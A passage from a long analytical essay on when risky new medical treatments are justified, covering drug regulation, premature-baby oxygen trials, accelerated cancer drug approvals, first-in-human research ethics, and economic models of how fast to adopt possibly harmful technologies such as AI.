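The prediction relies on only 15 years of data, in which the number of new drugs varied widely, falling from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's formula reproduces that fall, but a formula with four adjustable numbers can fit 15 points fairly well without predicting later years well. The thalidomide disaster may also have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law.

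Britain provides a partial check, because it had no such law in 1962. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Combined with the American decline, these ratios imply that British introductions also fell, by very roughly 15 per cent. Other causes may therefore explain some of the American decline, but probably not most of it. Peltzman thought the American law had also discouraged British companies, which hoped to sell their drugs in the United States.

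Peltzman's way of valuing drugs is more controversial. It assumes that doctors and patients find out fairly quickly which drugs work and stop buying the others. But a former medical director of a drug company had told the Senate that by the time doctors recognized a poor drug, the company had new ones to replace it. Peltzman repeated the calculation with experts' ratings of the drugs and still found a net cost. Reason, a libertarian magazine that admired his work, expected the FDA's defenders to reject the idea that consumers could judge a drug's effectiveness.

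His paper also leaves out drug safety, which he discussed in a longer study, even though fear of another thalidomide got the law through Congress. So there is good evidence that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but much weaker evidence that patients were worse off overall. According to Papanicolas, commentators now criticise foreign regulators instead, because cancer drugs available in the United States are missing from Europe.

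### Oxygen for premature babies

Doctors harmed premature babies first by giving them too much oxygen and then by giving them too little. In the 1940s, closed incubators let hospitals give babies high concentrations of oxygen for long periods. More babies survived, but thousands went blind from a disease now called retinopathy of prematurity, in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the retina and can detach it. Hospitals had no reliable way to monitor the oxygen, and doctors believed it could only help. *Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a history of the disease, says some babies breathed more than 70 per cent oxygen for weeks, whereas ordinary air contains 21 per cent.

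In 1953 a group of American hospitals began a controlled trial in babies who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth. Some received the usual treatment, more than 50 per cent oxygen for 28 days, and others received less. *Oxygen diffusion kinetics, buffering capacity and phenotype*, a review published in 2026, reports that reducing oxygen halved the rate of blinding eye disease. Death rates were almost the same, at 22 and 21 per cent.

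Hospitals concluded that they could safely restrict oxygen. But the trial had enrolled babies only when they were two days old, and many of those who most need oxygen die before then. Some hospitals went on to withhold oxygen in the first hours of life, though the trial gave no evidence about doing so.

In 1973 the British physiologist Kenneth Cross estimated that restricting oxygen had led to 16 deaths for every case of blindness it prevented. He compared the number of babies who died on their first day with the number expected from earlier trends. He attributed the whole difference to the restrictions, although other changes in care could have contributed, and his method cannot identify any individual baby who died for lack of oxygen. But even if his figure was ten times too high, 1.6 babies died for each child whose sight was saved. *Supplemental Oxygen in the Newborn* also concludes that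 decades of avoiding oxygen probably reduced survival among the smallest and sickest babies.

This case supports the critics' second premise. A child's blindness gave people an obvious reason to ask what the hospital had done, but a very premature baby's death on its first day did not, because such deaths were expected.

From the 1980s doctors could use a skin sensor to measure oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. In five later trials, researchers randomly assigned almost 5,000 babies born before 28 weeks of pregnancy to a saturation target of either 85–89 per cent or 91–95 per cent. The pooled results showed no clear difference in the trials' main measure, which combined death and major disability. But 19.9 per cent of the babies with the lower target died, compared with 17.1 per cent with the higher target. Fewer babies with the lower target needed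 treatment for eye disease, 10.9 per cent against 14.9 per cent.

For every 1,000 babies, the lower oxygen target meant about 28 more deaths and 40 fewer treatments for eye disease. Treatment usually saves a baby's sight, so the higher target looks better. But the trials compared only two ranges, and *Oxygen saturation targets in neonatal care* describes the best range as still unknown.

Some hospitals still give premature babies too much oxygen. *Oxygen blenders for prevention of retinopathy of prematurity are highly cost-effective*, a study in Uganda, cites an estimate that the disease left 20,000 babies worldwide blind or severely visually impaired in 2010. In poorer countries it now affects larger and more mature babies, possibly because hospitals lack modern equipment to regulate oxygen.

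### AIDS and the demand for early access

In the mid-1980s most people diagnosed with AIDS died within a couple of years, and doctors had no drug that worked against the virus. In the first large trial of zidovudine (AZT), 19 patients on the placebo died, compared with one on the drug. The FDA approved AZT in March 1987. Campaigners, many of them ill, wanted other experimental drugs just as quickly. In October 1988 members of the group ACT UP blockaded the FDA's headquarters. They argued that dying people should be free to take risks that would be foolish for healthy people.

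The campaign helped open two routes to new drugs. Under *expanded access*, which the FDA formalised in 1987, a doctor can give a seriously ill patient an unapproved drug outside a trial. Thousands of people received the AIDS drug didanosine this way before its approval in 1991. Econlib complains that doctors have to write a treatment protocol and submit it to a review board, and that companies have little reason to take part because they may charge only enough to recover their costs.

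The other route, *accelerated approval*, dates from 1992. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this route lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a *surrogate endpoint*, an early measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

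Surrogate measures, such as immune cell counts, can mislead. In the Concorde trial, British, Irish and French researchers gave zidovudine to people with HIV who had no symptoms, either immediately or only once they became ill. Immediate treatment raised immune cell counts, but after three years 92 per cent of that group were alive, compared with 94 per cent of those who had waited. Yet the FDA also relied on surrogate measures when it gave accelerated approval to some of the drugs in the combination treatments that followed, and American deaths from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. Waiting several years for survival data on those drugs would have been a terrible mistake.

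### What became of the drugs approved early

Most accelerated approvals are now for cancer treatments, and about three in five have led to full approval. Ronnebaum's May 2026 conference paper, *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, covers approvals from 1992 to 2025, excluding vaccines and gene therapies. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers all 344 granted up to the end of 2024. Tibau and colleagues studied 166 approvals granted up to 2022, all for cancer.

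| Source | Confirmed | Still pending | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronnebaum | 60% | 26% | 14% |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 54% | 32% | 13% |
| Tibau and colleagues (cancer only) | 61% | 20% | 18% |

The pending cases make the failure rate look lower than it is. Of the approvals in Ronnebaum's count that have reached a result, about one in five (14 of 74) ended in withdrawal. Lack of benefit was a much more common reason for withdrawal than safety.

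A cancer drug's approval can also be confirmed without a trial showing that patients live longer. Tibau and colleagues examined 102 confirmed approvals, and only 34 had a confirmatory trial that showed this. A drug that doesn't extend life can still be worth having if it improves quality of life, but only 14 of the 35 trials that reported on quality of life found an improvement.

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, come closest to measuring what patients would have lost by waiting. They studied about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, who received cancer drugs after accelerated approval but before the FDA's final decision. They estimate that early access gave these patients a combined 76,000 or so extra years of life by the end of 2022. That supports the critics' first premise, but three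 of the 90 approvals accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. More than half of the patients took drugs for uses with no proven survival benefit, and 17 per cent took them for uses that the FDA or the company later withdrew. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

Zepzelca is a recent failure. The FDA approved it in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown after chemotherapy, because it shrank tumours. The confirmatory trial enrolled 724 people. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that half of those on Zepzelca alone had died by 8.7 months, and half of those on older chemotherapy by 10.7 months. The difference may be due to chance, and Zepzelca caused fewer severe side effects, but for six years patients had taken a drug that did not help them live longer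 than the alternative. The FDA withdrew that approval on 30 September 2026.

Confirmatory trials could be faster. Tibau and colleagues found that they took a median of 2.8 years to lead to full approval if they were already under way when the FDA granted accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if they were not. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it. Since 2022, the law has let the FDA require that the trial start before accelerated approval is granted. Even so, *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 pending American approvals were overdue.

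### How strict should approval be?

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake about whether a drug works. A *Type I error* is approving a drug that doesn't work, and a *Type II error* is rejecting one that does. By convention, a useless drug should have no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. A stricter threshold means rejecting more effective drugs, unless the trial becomes larger and therefore slower.

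In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015; expanded in Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated which approval threshold would harm patients least. The 2015 paper uses American figures for deaths and disability to score the severity of each disease from 0 to 1. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment scores 0.07. Wrongly rejecting a drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as harmful per patient as wrongly approving one, but for prostate cancer it is slightly less harmful.

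If half of all the drugs tested work, the harm to expect from a wrong decision is

*½ × (chance of approving a useless drug × 0.07) + ½ × (chance of rejecting an effective drug × severity)*

The full model adds the harm to people in the trial and the cost of the delay as the trial gets larger. It then finds the trial size and threshold that make the total as small as possible:

| Disease | Severity | Best threshold | Effective drugs rejected |
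|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.8% |

For pancreatic cancer, a threshold of 27.9 per cent would do less expected harm than the usual 2.5 per cent, even though more than a quarter of useless drugs would pass. In a trial of the model's recommended size, with 1,027 patients in each group, the usual threshold would reject about 19 per cent of effective drugs. The formula then gives an expected harm of 0.069 per patient, nearly five times the 0.014 at the looser threshold. For prostate cancer, by contrast, loosening the threshold from 1.2 to 27.9 per cent would raise the expected harm about elevenfold, because it would approve many more useless drugs and very few more effective ones.

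Prostate cancer scores low because many men live with it for years on existing treatments. But a single threshold for the whole disease would be too strict for men whose cancer has spread to their bones and stopped responding to hormone therapy. The model also uses the same side-effect score for every drug, though a looser threshold would be hard to justify for a drug that already looked toxic.

The best threshold also depends heavily on how many of the drugs tested work. Montazerhodjat and Lo find that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent if 60 per cent of the drugs work instead of 50. The threshold itself could change that share, because companies decide which drugs to test. FEE, a free-market foundation, argues that strict rules make trials expensive and so reduce the number of good drugs that companies develop, a loss the model leaves out.

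A loose rule, though, could encourage companies to run trials of drugs they know don't work. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) puts the cost of a final-stage trial at $50 million. A company with a drug it knows is useless can expect to profit from a trial if the drug's chance of passing, multiplied by the value of approval, exceeds that cost. With a single trial and a 2.5 per cent threshold, approval would have to be worth more than $2 billion. At 27.9 per cent, about $180 million would be enough. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) therefore suggests that the FDA might relax its threshold for less lucrative drugs.

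If weaker candidates reduced the share of effective drugs to 30 per cent, the equations in the 2015 paper would give a threshold of about 11 per cent for pancreatic cancer. That is much stricter than 27.9 per cent, but still more than four times the usual threshold.

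## Published tests for a justified first use

Montazerhodjat and Lo could calculate an approval threshold because they studied drugs in large trials, where an official can at least guess what share of the drugs work. A doctor about to try something on a person for the first time often can't guess even that. Several physicians and ethicists have proposed tests for deciding when such a first use is justified.

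### Moore's conditions for a new operation

Francis Moore ran the surgical department in Boston where Joseph Murray performed the first successful kidney transplant in 1954. He later set three conditions for trying a new operation on a patient:

- *Laboratory background*: research, usually in animals, gives good reason to think the operation can work.
- *Field strength*: the team has the skill and experience to operate and to deal with what follows.
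- *Institutional stability*: the hospital can support the team and its patients for as long as they need it.

In a panel discussion on MDedge, the physician Mark Siegler recalled that Moore also told doctors to consider an institution's ethical climate and whether the people behind an innovation wanted to help patients or to gain money and prestige.

The surgeons who rushed into heart transplants in 1968 had a fair laboratory background, but most lacked field strength because they did not know how to manage rejection.

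Moore's conditions don't specify how much laboratory work is enough. In *Beyond Montreal*, Pannekoek (2026) criticises guidelines for uterus transplants that rely on these conditions. The guidelines restrict the operation to genetic women, apparently on the grounds that there was too little research on anyone else. Pannekoek replies that surgeons now have more evidence for extending the operation than they had for starting it, and that judgements about what counts as "sufficient" research are subjective and easily biased.

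Frank Chervenak and Laurence McCullough wrote more definite criteria for surgery on fetuses, partly to prevent premature trials. According to *Ethical challenges in conducting maternal-fetal surgery trials*, the criteria require animal results suggesting that the operation could save the fetus's life or prevent serious, irreversible harm, so they rule out surgery for minor defects. The trial must also keep the danger to the fetus as low as possible, and the risks to the pregnant woman must be low or manageable.

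### Disagreement among experts

A doctor who believes treatment B is better than treatment A seems to wrong every patient whom a randomised trial assigns to A. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, proposed a solution to this problem.

Ethicists already used *equipoise* to mean a doctor's own uncertainty about which treatment is better. If that requires the evidence to balance exactly, a hunch or the first pair of results is enough to upset it. The first pair counts for as much in the final analysis as the last. Freedman instead proposed *clinical equipoise*, meaning honest disagreement among expert doctors. On this view, a trial is ethical if experts disagree at the start and the trial is good enough that its result should settle the disagreement. A doctor who prefers one treatment can still take part if she accepts that competent colleagues prefer the other.

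The 1953 trial of oxygen for premature babies met this standard, since some doctors thought generous oxygen saved lives and others suspected it caused blindness. The test of Brodie's polio vaccine in four towns was far too small to give a conclusive result, so it did not meet the standard.

Ethicists still argue about the idea. Rid and Miller think the requirement was a mistake from the start, while Hey, London and Weijer defend it as the answer to the problem of randomisation. Miller had earlier argued, with Howard Brody, that researchers do not owe participants the same duty of treatment that doctors owe patients.

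Clinical equipoise, which requires experts to disagree about which treatment is better, is a poor test for first uses. Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology*, accept it for conventional phase 3 trials but not for first trials in people. Before a first trial, hardly any expert believes that the new treatment is already better than the usual one. Nobody thought that the OTC vector would serve Jesse Gelsinger better than his diet and drugs, but that alone can't condemn the trial, because the same is true of most phase 1 trials.

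Insulin did not fit either, for the opposite reason. Freedman allows for the rare treatment whose first results convince everyone. Once the purified extract had worked in several patients, a doctor would have struggled to defend giving a dying child a placebo to make a fair comparison.

### What a first trial is for

The ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman, of McGill University in Montreal, developed an account that does fit first uses. His *Gene Transfer and the Ethics of First-in-Human Research* traces some of gene therapy's troubles to ethical ideas borrowed from controlled trials. Doctors in those trials know roughly what might go wrong, but in a first trial they often don't. According to *Ethics of Early Clinical Trials of Bio-Artificial Organs*, he regards every new treatment as "born guilty", a poison until researchers learn how to use it.

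According to *A theoretical framework for early human studies* (Kimmelman, 2012), researchers starting human trials cannot name all the possible harms or put reliable probabilities on the ones they can name. They also don't know the right dose, timing, patients or supporting treatments. Early trials should find at least one combination of these that looks promising. They should also find its limits, which requires giving some participants too little of the treatment and others too much.

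So researchers cannot honestly present such a trial as treatment. In early cancer trials, about one participant in 200 dies because of the drug. Kimmelman justifies that risk by the knowledge the trials produce, which helps later patients whether the treatment succeeds or researchers learn to abandon it.

This can look inconsistent, because Kimmelman says that a benefit to one patient cannot make up for harm to another, yet the later patients are also other people. The best answer is probably consent. A volunteer can choose to take a risk for strangers, as Gelsinger did, but only if researchers tell him plainly that he is doing so. Gelsinger's father had not understood the trial that way.

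If researchers justify a first use by the knowledge it will produce, they also have to be ready to learn from a bad result. Investigators learned from the leukaemias in the immune deficiency trials, but in Philadelphia no earlier blood samples remained to help explain Gelsinger's reaction.

Kimmelman also wants the step from laboratory to patient to be short. *Designing Preclinical Studies in Germline Gene Editing* quotes his rule that a first trial should not exceed "a modest translational distance". The step was short for insulin, because the diabetic dogs and Leonard Thompson lacked the same hormone and the doctors could measure blood sugar in both. The step in Philadelphia may have been longer than it looked. If an earlier infection had primed Gelsinger's immune system, as Wilson suspects, tests on mice that had never had the infection could not have revealed the danger. Nobody has a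 unit for this distance, so two committees could disagree about whether the same proposal meets the rule.

Researchers cannot eliminate the risk of a first use. *Initial heritable genome editing* describes a dilemma in which a first use seems wrong until researchers have shown that it is safe, but they cannot show that without a first use. Editing embryos makes the dilemma worse, because the children who would bear the risk cannot consent.

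Researchers also have to decide who goes first. *Who should be included in first-in-human trials?* finds that studies of the question consistently stress the balance of risks and benefits and the scientific value of the trial. People who accept both criteria can still disagree, as they did when the American company Geron gave an experimental cell treatment to people with recent spinal cord injuries. Critics pointed out that these patients had something to lose, because they might still recover slightly on their own. Defenders said that they were also the most likely to benefit. Kimmelman suggests settling questions of safety and delivery in people with older injuries before moving to recent ones. *Testicular tissue re-implantation and the ‘hostile testis’* recommends starting with a patient in whom the procedure is likely to work, to prove that it can, and Gelsinger was a poor choice by both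 this standard and Kimmelman's.

*New oncology trial designs and equipoise* (Kimmelman, 2026) proposes a broader kind of equipoise that also covers early trials. Experts should be divided about the next decision, which early on is whether a drug is worth testing further. The trial should then yield as much information per patient as possible and end once the experts agree. If it continues into a comparison with the usual treatment, participants should be asked for consent again, because they are now agreeing to something different.

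### Widening an operation in stages

A group of surgeons and researchers based in Oxford published the IDEAL framework for surgery in 2009. It matches the type of study to the stage an operation has reached:

1. *Idea.* A surgeon tries the operation on one or a few patients and reports every result.
2. *Development.* A small team refines it on more patients and records each change.
3. *Exploration.* More surgeons learn the operation, pool their results and plan a fair comparison.
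4. *Assessment.* They compare it with the usual treatment, in a randomised trial if possible.
5. *Long-term study.* Doctors keep records of patients to find rare and late harm.

Clinical equipoise belongs at the assessment stage. Moore's conditions and Kimmelman's account matter most before it.

Uterus transplants allow an unusually direct comparison between prepared and unprepared first attempts. *Uterus transplantation and beyond* says that surgeons made the first two attempts, in 2000 and 2011, without any research preparation. The 2000 transplant failed. A Swedish team under Mats Brännström worked for more than a decade on mice, rats, pigs, sheep and baboons before operating on women. *Involving Animal Models in Uterine Transplantation* reports that seven of the team's nine transplants succeeded and that the women had eight healthy children, the first in 2014. Preparation probably explains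 much of the difference, but two unprepared attempts are too few to be sure. The woman who received a uterus in 2011 also eventually had a child, in 2020, but that doesn't change the fact that her surgeons chose to operate without research preparation.

A hospital new to uterus transplants cannot assume it will match the Swedish results. *Uterus Transplantation as a Surgical Innovation* argues that new programmes are still at an early stage of IDEAL, because their surgeons have little experience and are likely to change the method. Cutter Laboratories had the same problem in 1955, when it made a vaccine that other manufacturers had already made successfully.

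Some surgeons think this kind of caution slows progress too much. In The Hospitalist's *Transplant innovation and ethical challenges*, one speaker doubts that transplantation would be "even a tenth as far along" if surgeons had proceeded step by step. Heart transplants don't fit that view well, since much of the progress came from the few centres that carried on patiently after the rush of 1968.

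But colleagues can also be wrong to refuse. In September 1985 the German surgeon Erich Mühe removed a gallbladder by keyhole surgery, and the German Surgical Society rejected him, as Papadia (2026) recounts in *The Pioneer, the Reprimand, and the Surgical Innovation Framework We Ignored*. Keyhole surgery is now the usual way to remove a gallbladder. Under a framework like IDEAL, the society could have let Mühe continue with a few patients and publish every result, without endorsing the operation.

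### Seven questions

These proposals overlap, and together with the history of the cases they suggest seven questions about a first use:

1. How severe is the illness, and what other treatment could the patient have?
2. Does the evidence cover the people who will take the risk?
3. How soon would harm appear, and would anyone recognise it?
4. Can doctors control the dose and the number of people who receive it?
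5. Can they stop, and would stopping end the harm?
6. Have the people at risk agreed, knowing what the researchers know?
7. Who profits, and do the same people control the news about harm?

The answers to these tests can change while the technology stays the same. In 1964 the surgeon Michael Woodruff set four conditions for taking a kidney from a living donor, which Lantos and Siegler list in *Re-evaluating Donor Criteria*: the recipient would otherwise die, the donor is healthy, the donation is voluntary, and the donor knows both the risks and the considerable chance that the kidney will not help. Dialysis then became widely available and could keep patients alive without a transplant. Surgeons who wanted to keep using living donors, about one in 1,600 of whom died, had to show that a transplant gave recipients a longer or better life than dialysis did. The drug griseofulvin changed the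 case for treating ringworm with radiation in the same way.

| Case | Illness and alternatives | Evidence for this group | Harm appeared | Dose and scale | Stopping | Consent | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radium tonics, late 1920s | Mostly minor complaints | No proof of benefit | After years | Buyers chose the dose | Radium stayed in bone | Seller called it harmless | Seller |
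| Ringworm irradiation | Not fatal; poor ointments | Little on low doses | After six years or more | Controlled dose, huge scale | Damage already done | Size of risk unknown | No single seller |
| Thalidomide in pregnancy | Nausea, poor sleep | None in early pregnancy | At birth | Wide, often uncontrolled sale | Injuries permanent | Maker called it safe | Manufacturer |
| Gelsinger trial | Mild, under control | Animals, few volunteers | Within a day | Small trial, high dose | Virus not removable | Form omitted monkey deaths | Lead researcher's company |
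| Immune deficiency trials | Fatal; risky transplants | Cancer risk underestimated | After two to six years | 20 boys | Inserted gene permanent | Parents decided | No obvious seller |
| Insulin, 1922 | Fatal; starvation diet | Mainly dogs | Within hours | Adjustable, few patients | Wore off quickly | Father agreed | Licensed makers, later |
| Polio vaccines, 1935 | Healthy children | Far too few people | Within two weeks | Thousands of children | Paralysis often permanent | Kolmer called his safe | Mainly reputations |

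### Which questions separate the cases

Using insulin was justified, and the immune deficiency trials probably were too. The other five were not, although using X-rays for a stubborn case of ringworm before 1960 came close.

Kolmer had tried his polio vaccine on 27 people before declaring it ready, whereas the Toronto team had little human evidence for insulin beyond Banting's test on himself. A rule that required 20 human volunteers would have let Kolmer vaccinate healthy children and kept insulin from Leonard Thompson, who was dying. The amount of prior testing therefore cannot show by itself whether a first use is justified.

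The two cases also differ in how easily doctors could see a benefit, which the seven questions don't cover. Doctors could see insulin work within hours in a single patient, but a test of one polio vaccine would have needed thousands of children. Doctors who can't tell whether a treatment works may go on accepting its harm when it has no benefit.

How quickly harm appears is a weaker test of a justified first use than one might expect. Paralysis followed the 1935 vaccines within two weeks, but thousands of children had received them before anyone connected the cases. Fast harm is useful as a warning only if the warning arrives before use widens. In gene therapy, judging by speed would favor the less justified trial, since harm appeared much sooner in the Gelsinger trial than in the better-justified trials in Paris and London. Reversibility doesn't separate these trials either, because no one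 could remove the virus or the inserted genes.

The gene therapy trials differ in disease severity, alternatives, disclosure and financial interest. All four factors favour the trials in Paris and London, so comparing the trials doesn't show which factor matters most. Comparing two uses of the same agent is more helpful. X-rays were a reasonable risk for gas gangrene but not for mild ringworm, largely because gas gangrene was about to kill the patient.

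A severe illness isn't enough to justify a first use, however, because Peteosthor was unjustified even for bone tuberculosis. It isn't necessary either, since the 1954 trial of Salk's vaccine was justified even though the children were healthy. Its organisers had much better evidence than Kolmer had, and their design could detect both success and failure.

The uterus transplants were for conditions of roughly equal severity, but surgeons prepared for them differently. Women who want the operation are not dying, and some can adopt or use a surrogate, so surgeons had little excuse for skipping the animal work. The more dangerous it is for a patient to wait, the less evidence a doctor seems to need before starting, provided there is some real reason to expect a benefit.

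A signed consent form does little to distinguish a justified first use from an unjustified one. Gelsinger signed one, and parents applied for the 1935 vaccine study, while the boys in the immune deficiency trials were too young to consent. A better test is whether people knew what the researchers knew. Even with full consent, the doctor remains responsible. As Woodruff wrote of kidney donors, the question is "whether the doctor is right to allow him to do so".

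Profit alone is also a poor test of whether a first use was justified. Eli Lilly made money from insulin and Bayer from radium-223, both useful treatments, while no company was behind the harmful use of radiation to treat ringworm. Profit did the most damage where the people who gained could also withhold evidence of harm, as Grünenthal, Merrell and the U.S. Radium Corporation did.

### Criteria chosen afterwards

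A sceptic can object that anyone who already knows the verdicts could find questions to fit them. With only seven cases, this is a serious problem. If coin tosses decided the answers to a yes-or-no question about each case, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that the answers perfectly separated the two justified cases from the other five. With seven such questions, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent, and with 30 it is about 38 per cent. Historians looking for patterns can easily consider 30 questions and write about only the best one.

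Some of the criteria came before the cases. Woodruff published his conditions in 1964, Moore and Freedman wrote in the 1980s, and Orkin and Motulsky called for more laboratory work almost four years before Gelsinger died. Surgeons who attempted a uterus transplant in 2000 could have looked up Moore's conditions. Gene therapy's failures provide less independent support for Kimmelman's account, because he developed it partly from them.

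A fair test would use proposals that nobody has yet tried. Assessors would fix the questions and scoring method, then estimate each proposal's chances of serious harm and of benefit. They would have to include every proposal from, say, one regulator in one year, so that little-known failures and successes counted as much as famous disasters. Years later, someone else would compare the estimates with the results. Of 100 proposals with an estimated 10 per cent chance of serious harm, about ten should have caused it, so a single death would not by itself prove the assessors wrong.

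*Predicting harms and benefits in translational trials* points out that ethical judgements about first trials depend on predictions, which can be checked. These predictions may be inaccurate. Kimmelman told The ASCO Post that even experts have great difficulty telling which treatments in trials will show a positive effect. Assessments based on the seven questions would therefore have to be more accurate than both expert opinion and a simple average of past results. To test this, researchers would need many proposals. If 10 per cent of those the assessors approved caused serious harm, and 20 per cent of those they advised against, researchers would need about 200 in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.

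The hardest problem is that committees stop many of the proposals they think premature. In 1999 the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which had earlier approved the Philadelphia trial, decided that it was too soon for gene transfer in the womb (King and Iltis, 2014, *Cell-based interventions in utero*). A fair test needs advance verdicts like this one, but if every researcher obeys them, nobody learns whether they were right. Assessors could look for proposals that one country allows and another refuses. For borderline proposals, a funder could also choose at random which start now and which wait for another year of laboratory work.

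## Mathematical models of when to adopt

Tests for a first use have a yes-or-no result. Economists have asked the related question of how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Most of the recent models concern AI, but much of their reasoning applies equally to X-rays or sedatives.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a technology brings a benefit worth 1 in each of two periods. There is a 20 per cent chance that it also does damage worth 4 in each period. Benefits and damage in the second period count 0.9 times as much as in the first. The expected gain per period is 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2, so the technology looks worth adopting. If adoption is irreversible, adopting at once is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38.

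Now suppose that society waits one period, during which researchers find out whether the technology is harmful. Society then adopts it only if it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72, nearly twice as much as adopting immediately. If the researchers learn nothing, waiting only delays the gain and is worth 0.18. The difference, 0.54, is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Henry.

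If society could drop the technology as soon as it proved harmful, adopting at once would be worth 0.92, because society would gain 0.2 in the first period and still have the 0.72 to come. Waiting is therefore better only when adoption is hard to undo and more information is coming.

A model of when to adopt also has to specify where information about the consequences comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which it arrives with time whether or not anyone goes ahead. Economists writing about AI forty years later disagree about the same assumption.

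### If time alone reveals the harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. A disaster may occur, meaning that the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. One of the paper's examples is schools, which might find it impossible to remove language models even after learning that the models harm students.

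Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year. Each quiet year is then mild evidence of safety, and μ falls according to

*dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)*

In their example, the probability μ that a disaster is coming starts at 20 per cent. The arrival rate λ is 0.05 a year, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. If none has happened after 20 years, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years it is about 3 per cent.

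Write *Q_N* for what a sector produces with the new technology and *Q_O* for what it produces with the old one. After a disaster, the new technology does damage worth *D* times its output each year. The sector should switch once

*Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]*

The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster arrives, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the loss from being stuck forever, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the new one's damage exceeds its output. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate *g* turns a growing yearly loss into a single sum.

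Because *D* differs between sectors, those where it is lowest should switch first, and others should follow as μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows. Acemoglu and Lensman let *D* range from 1 to 5 and set η at one half, the discount rate at 4 per cent and the old technology's growth at 2 per cent. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

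That is their most surprising result, and it has two causes. First, they assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so a technology that improves faster would do more harm to a sector that can't stop using it. Second, when growth is close to the discount rate, the distant future counts for so much that a permanent loss matters far more than a few years' delay.

Under the switching rule, adoption of the faster technology should start sooner but spread more slowly. The first sectors should adopt it after about 9 years, compared with about 18 for the slower technology, because it becomes clearly better sooner. By year 40, however, the faster technology should have reached 30 per cent of sectors and the slower one 78 per cent.

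The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3.8 per cent growth and a 4 per cent discount rate, *ρ − g_N* is only 0.002, and dividing by it multiplies the yearly damage by 500. At 2.6 per cent growth the multiplier is 71. At a 6 per cent discount rate, with everything else unchanged, the faster technology should reach full adoption first, after about 24 years instead of 31. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Their example therefore gives a reason for delay where greater capability means greater damage and a mistake would be permanent, but it does not support a general rule that fast-moving technologies need longer delays.

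Their argument for regulation is more familiar. A firm that bears only part of the damage will switch too early, and the wrong firms may switch first. A social media platform, for instance, may profit from disinformation that could be disastrous for democracy. In the model, a separate tax for each sector could correct this. Where regulators can't set such taxes, they could bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date and leave the others free to use it.

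### If only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector has adopted the technology or none has. They assume this for simplicity and acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about misuse. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the model's conclusions depend heavily on this assumption. He distinguishes "lab learning", which needs only time and testing, from learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through real use.

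His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each, and if the technology is harmful it also does damage *d*, which is greater than *b*. The prior probability of harm is μ, and δ is the weight on the second period. A planner chooses *x*, the extent of adoption in the first period, between 0 and 1. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out with probability *x*, so wider use teaches more. After a first period with no sign of harm, the planner's belief falls to

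*μ(1 − x)/(1 − μx)*

Take the reversible case first. With full adoption the planner certainly learns the truth, and continues only if the technology is safe. The expected payoff is

*(b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b*

This is positive as long as

*μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)*

With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. Without learning, the planner would adopt only if *b* exceeded *μd*, that is, if the prior were below 0.25. When the prior is between 0.25 and 0.39, the planner should adopt the technology even though its expected value in the first period is negative, because the knowledge gained is worth more than the expected loss.

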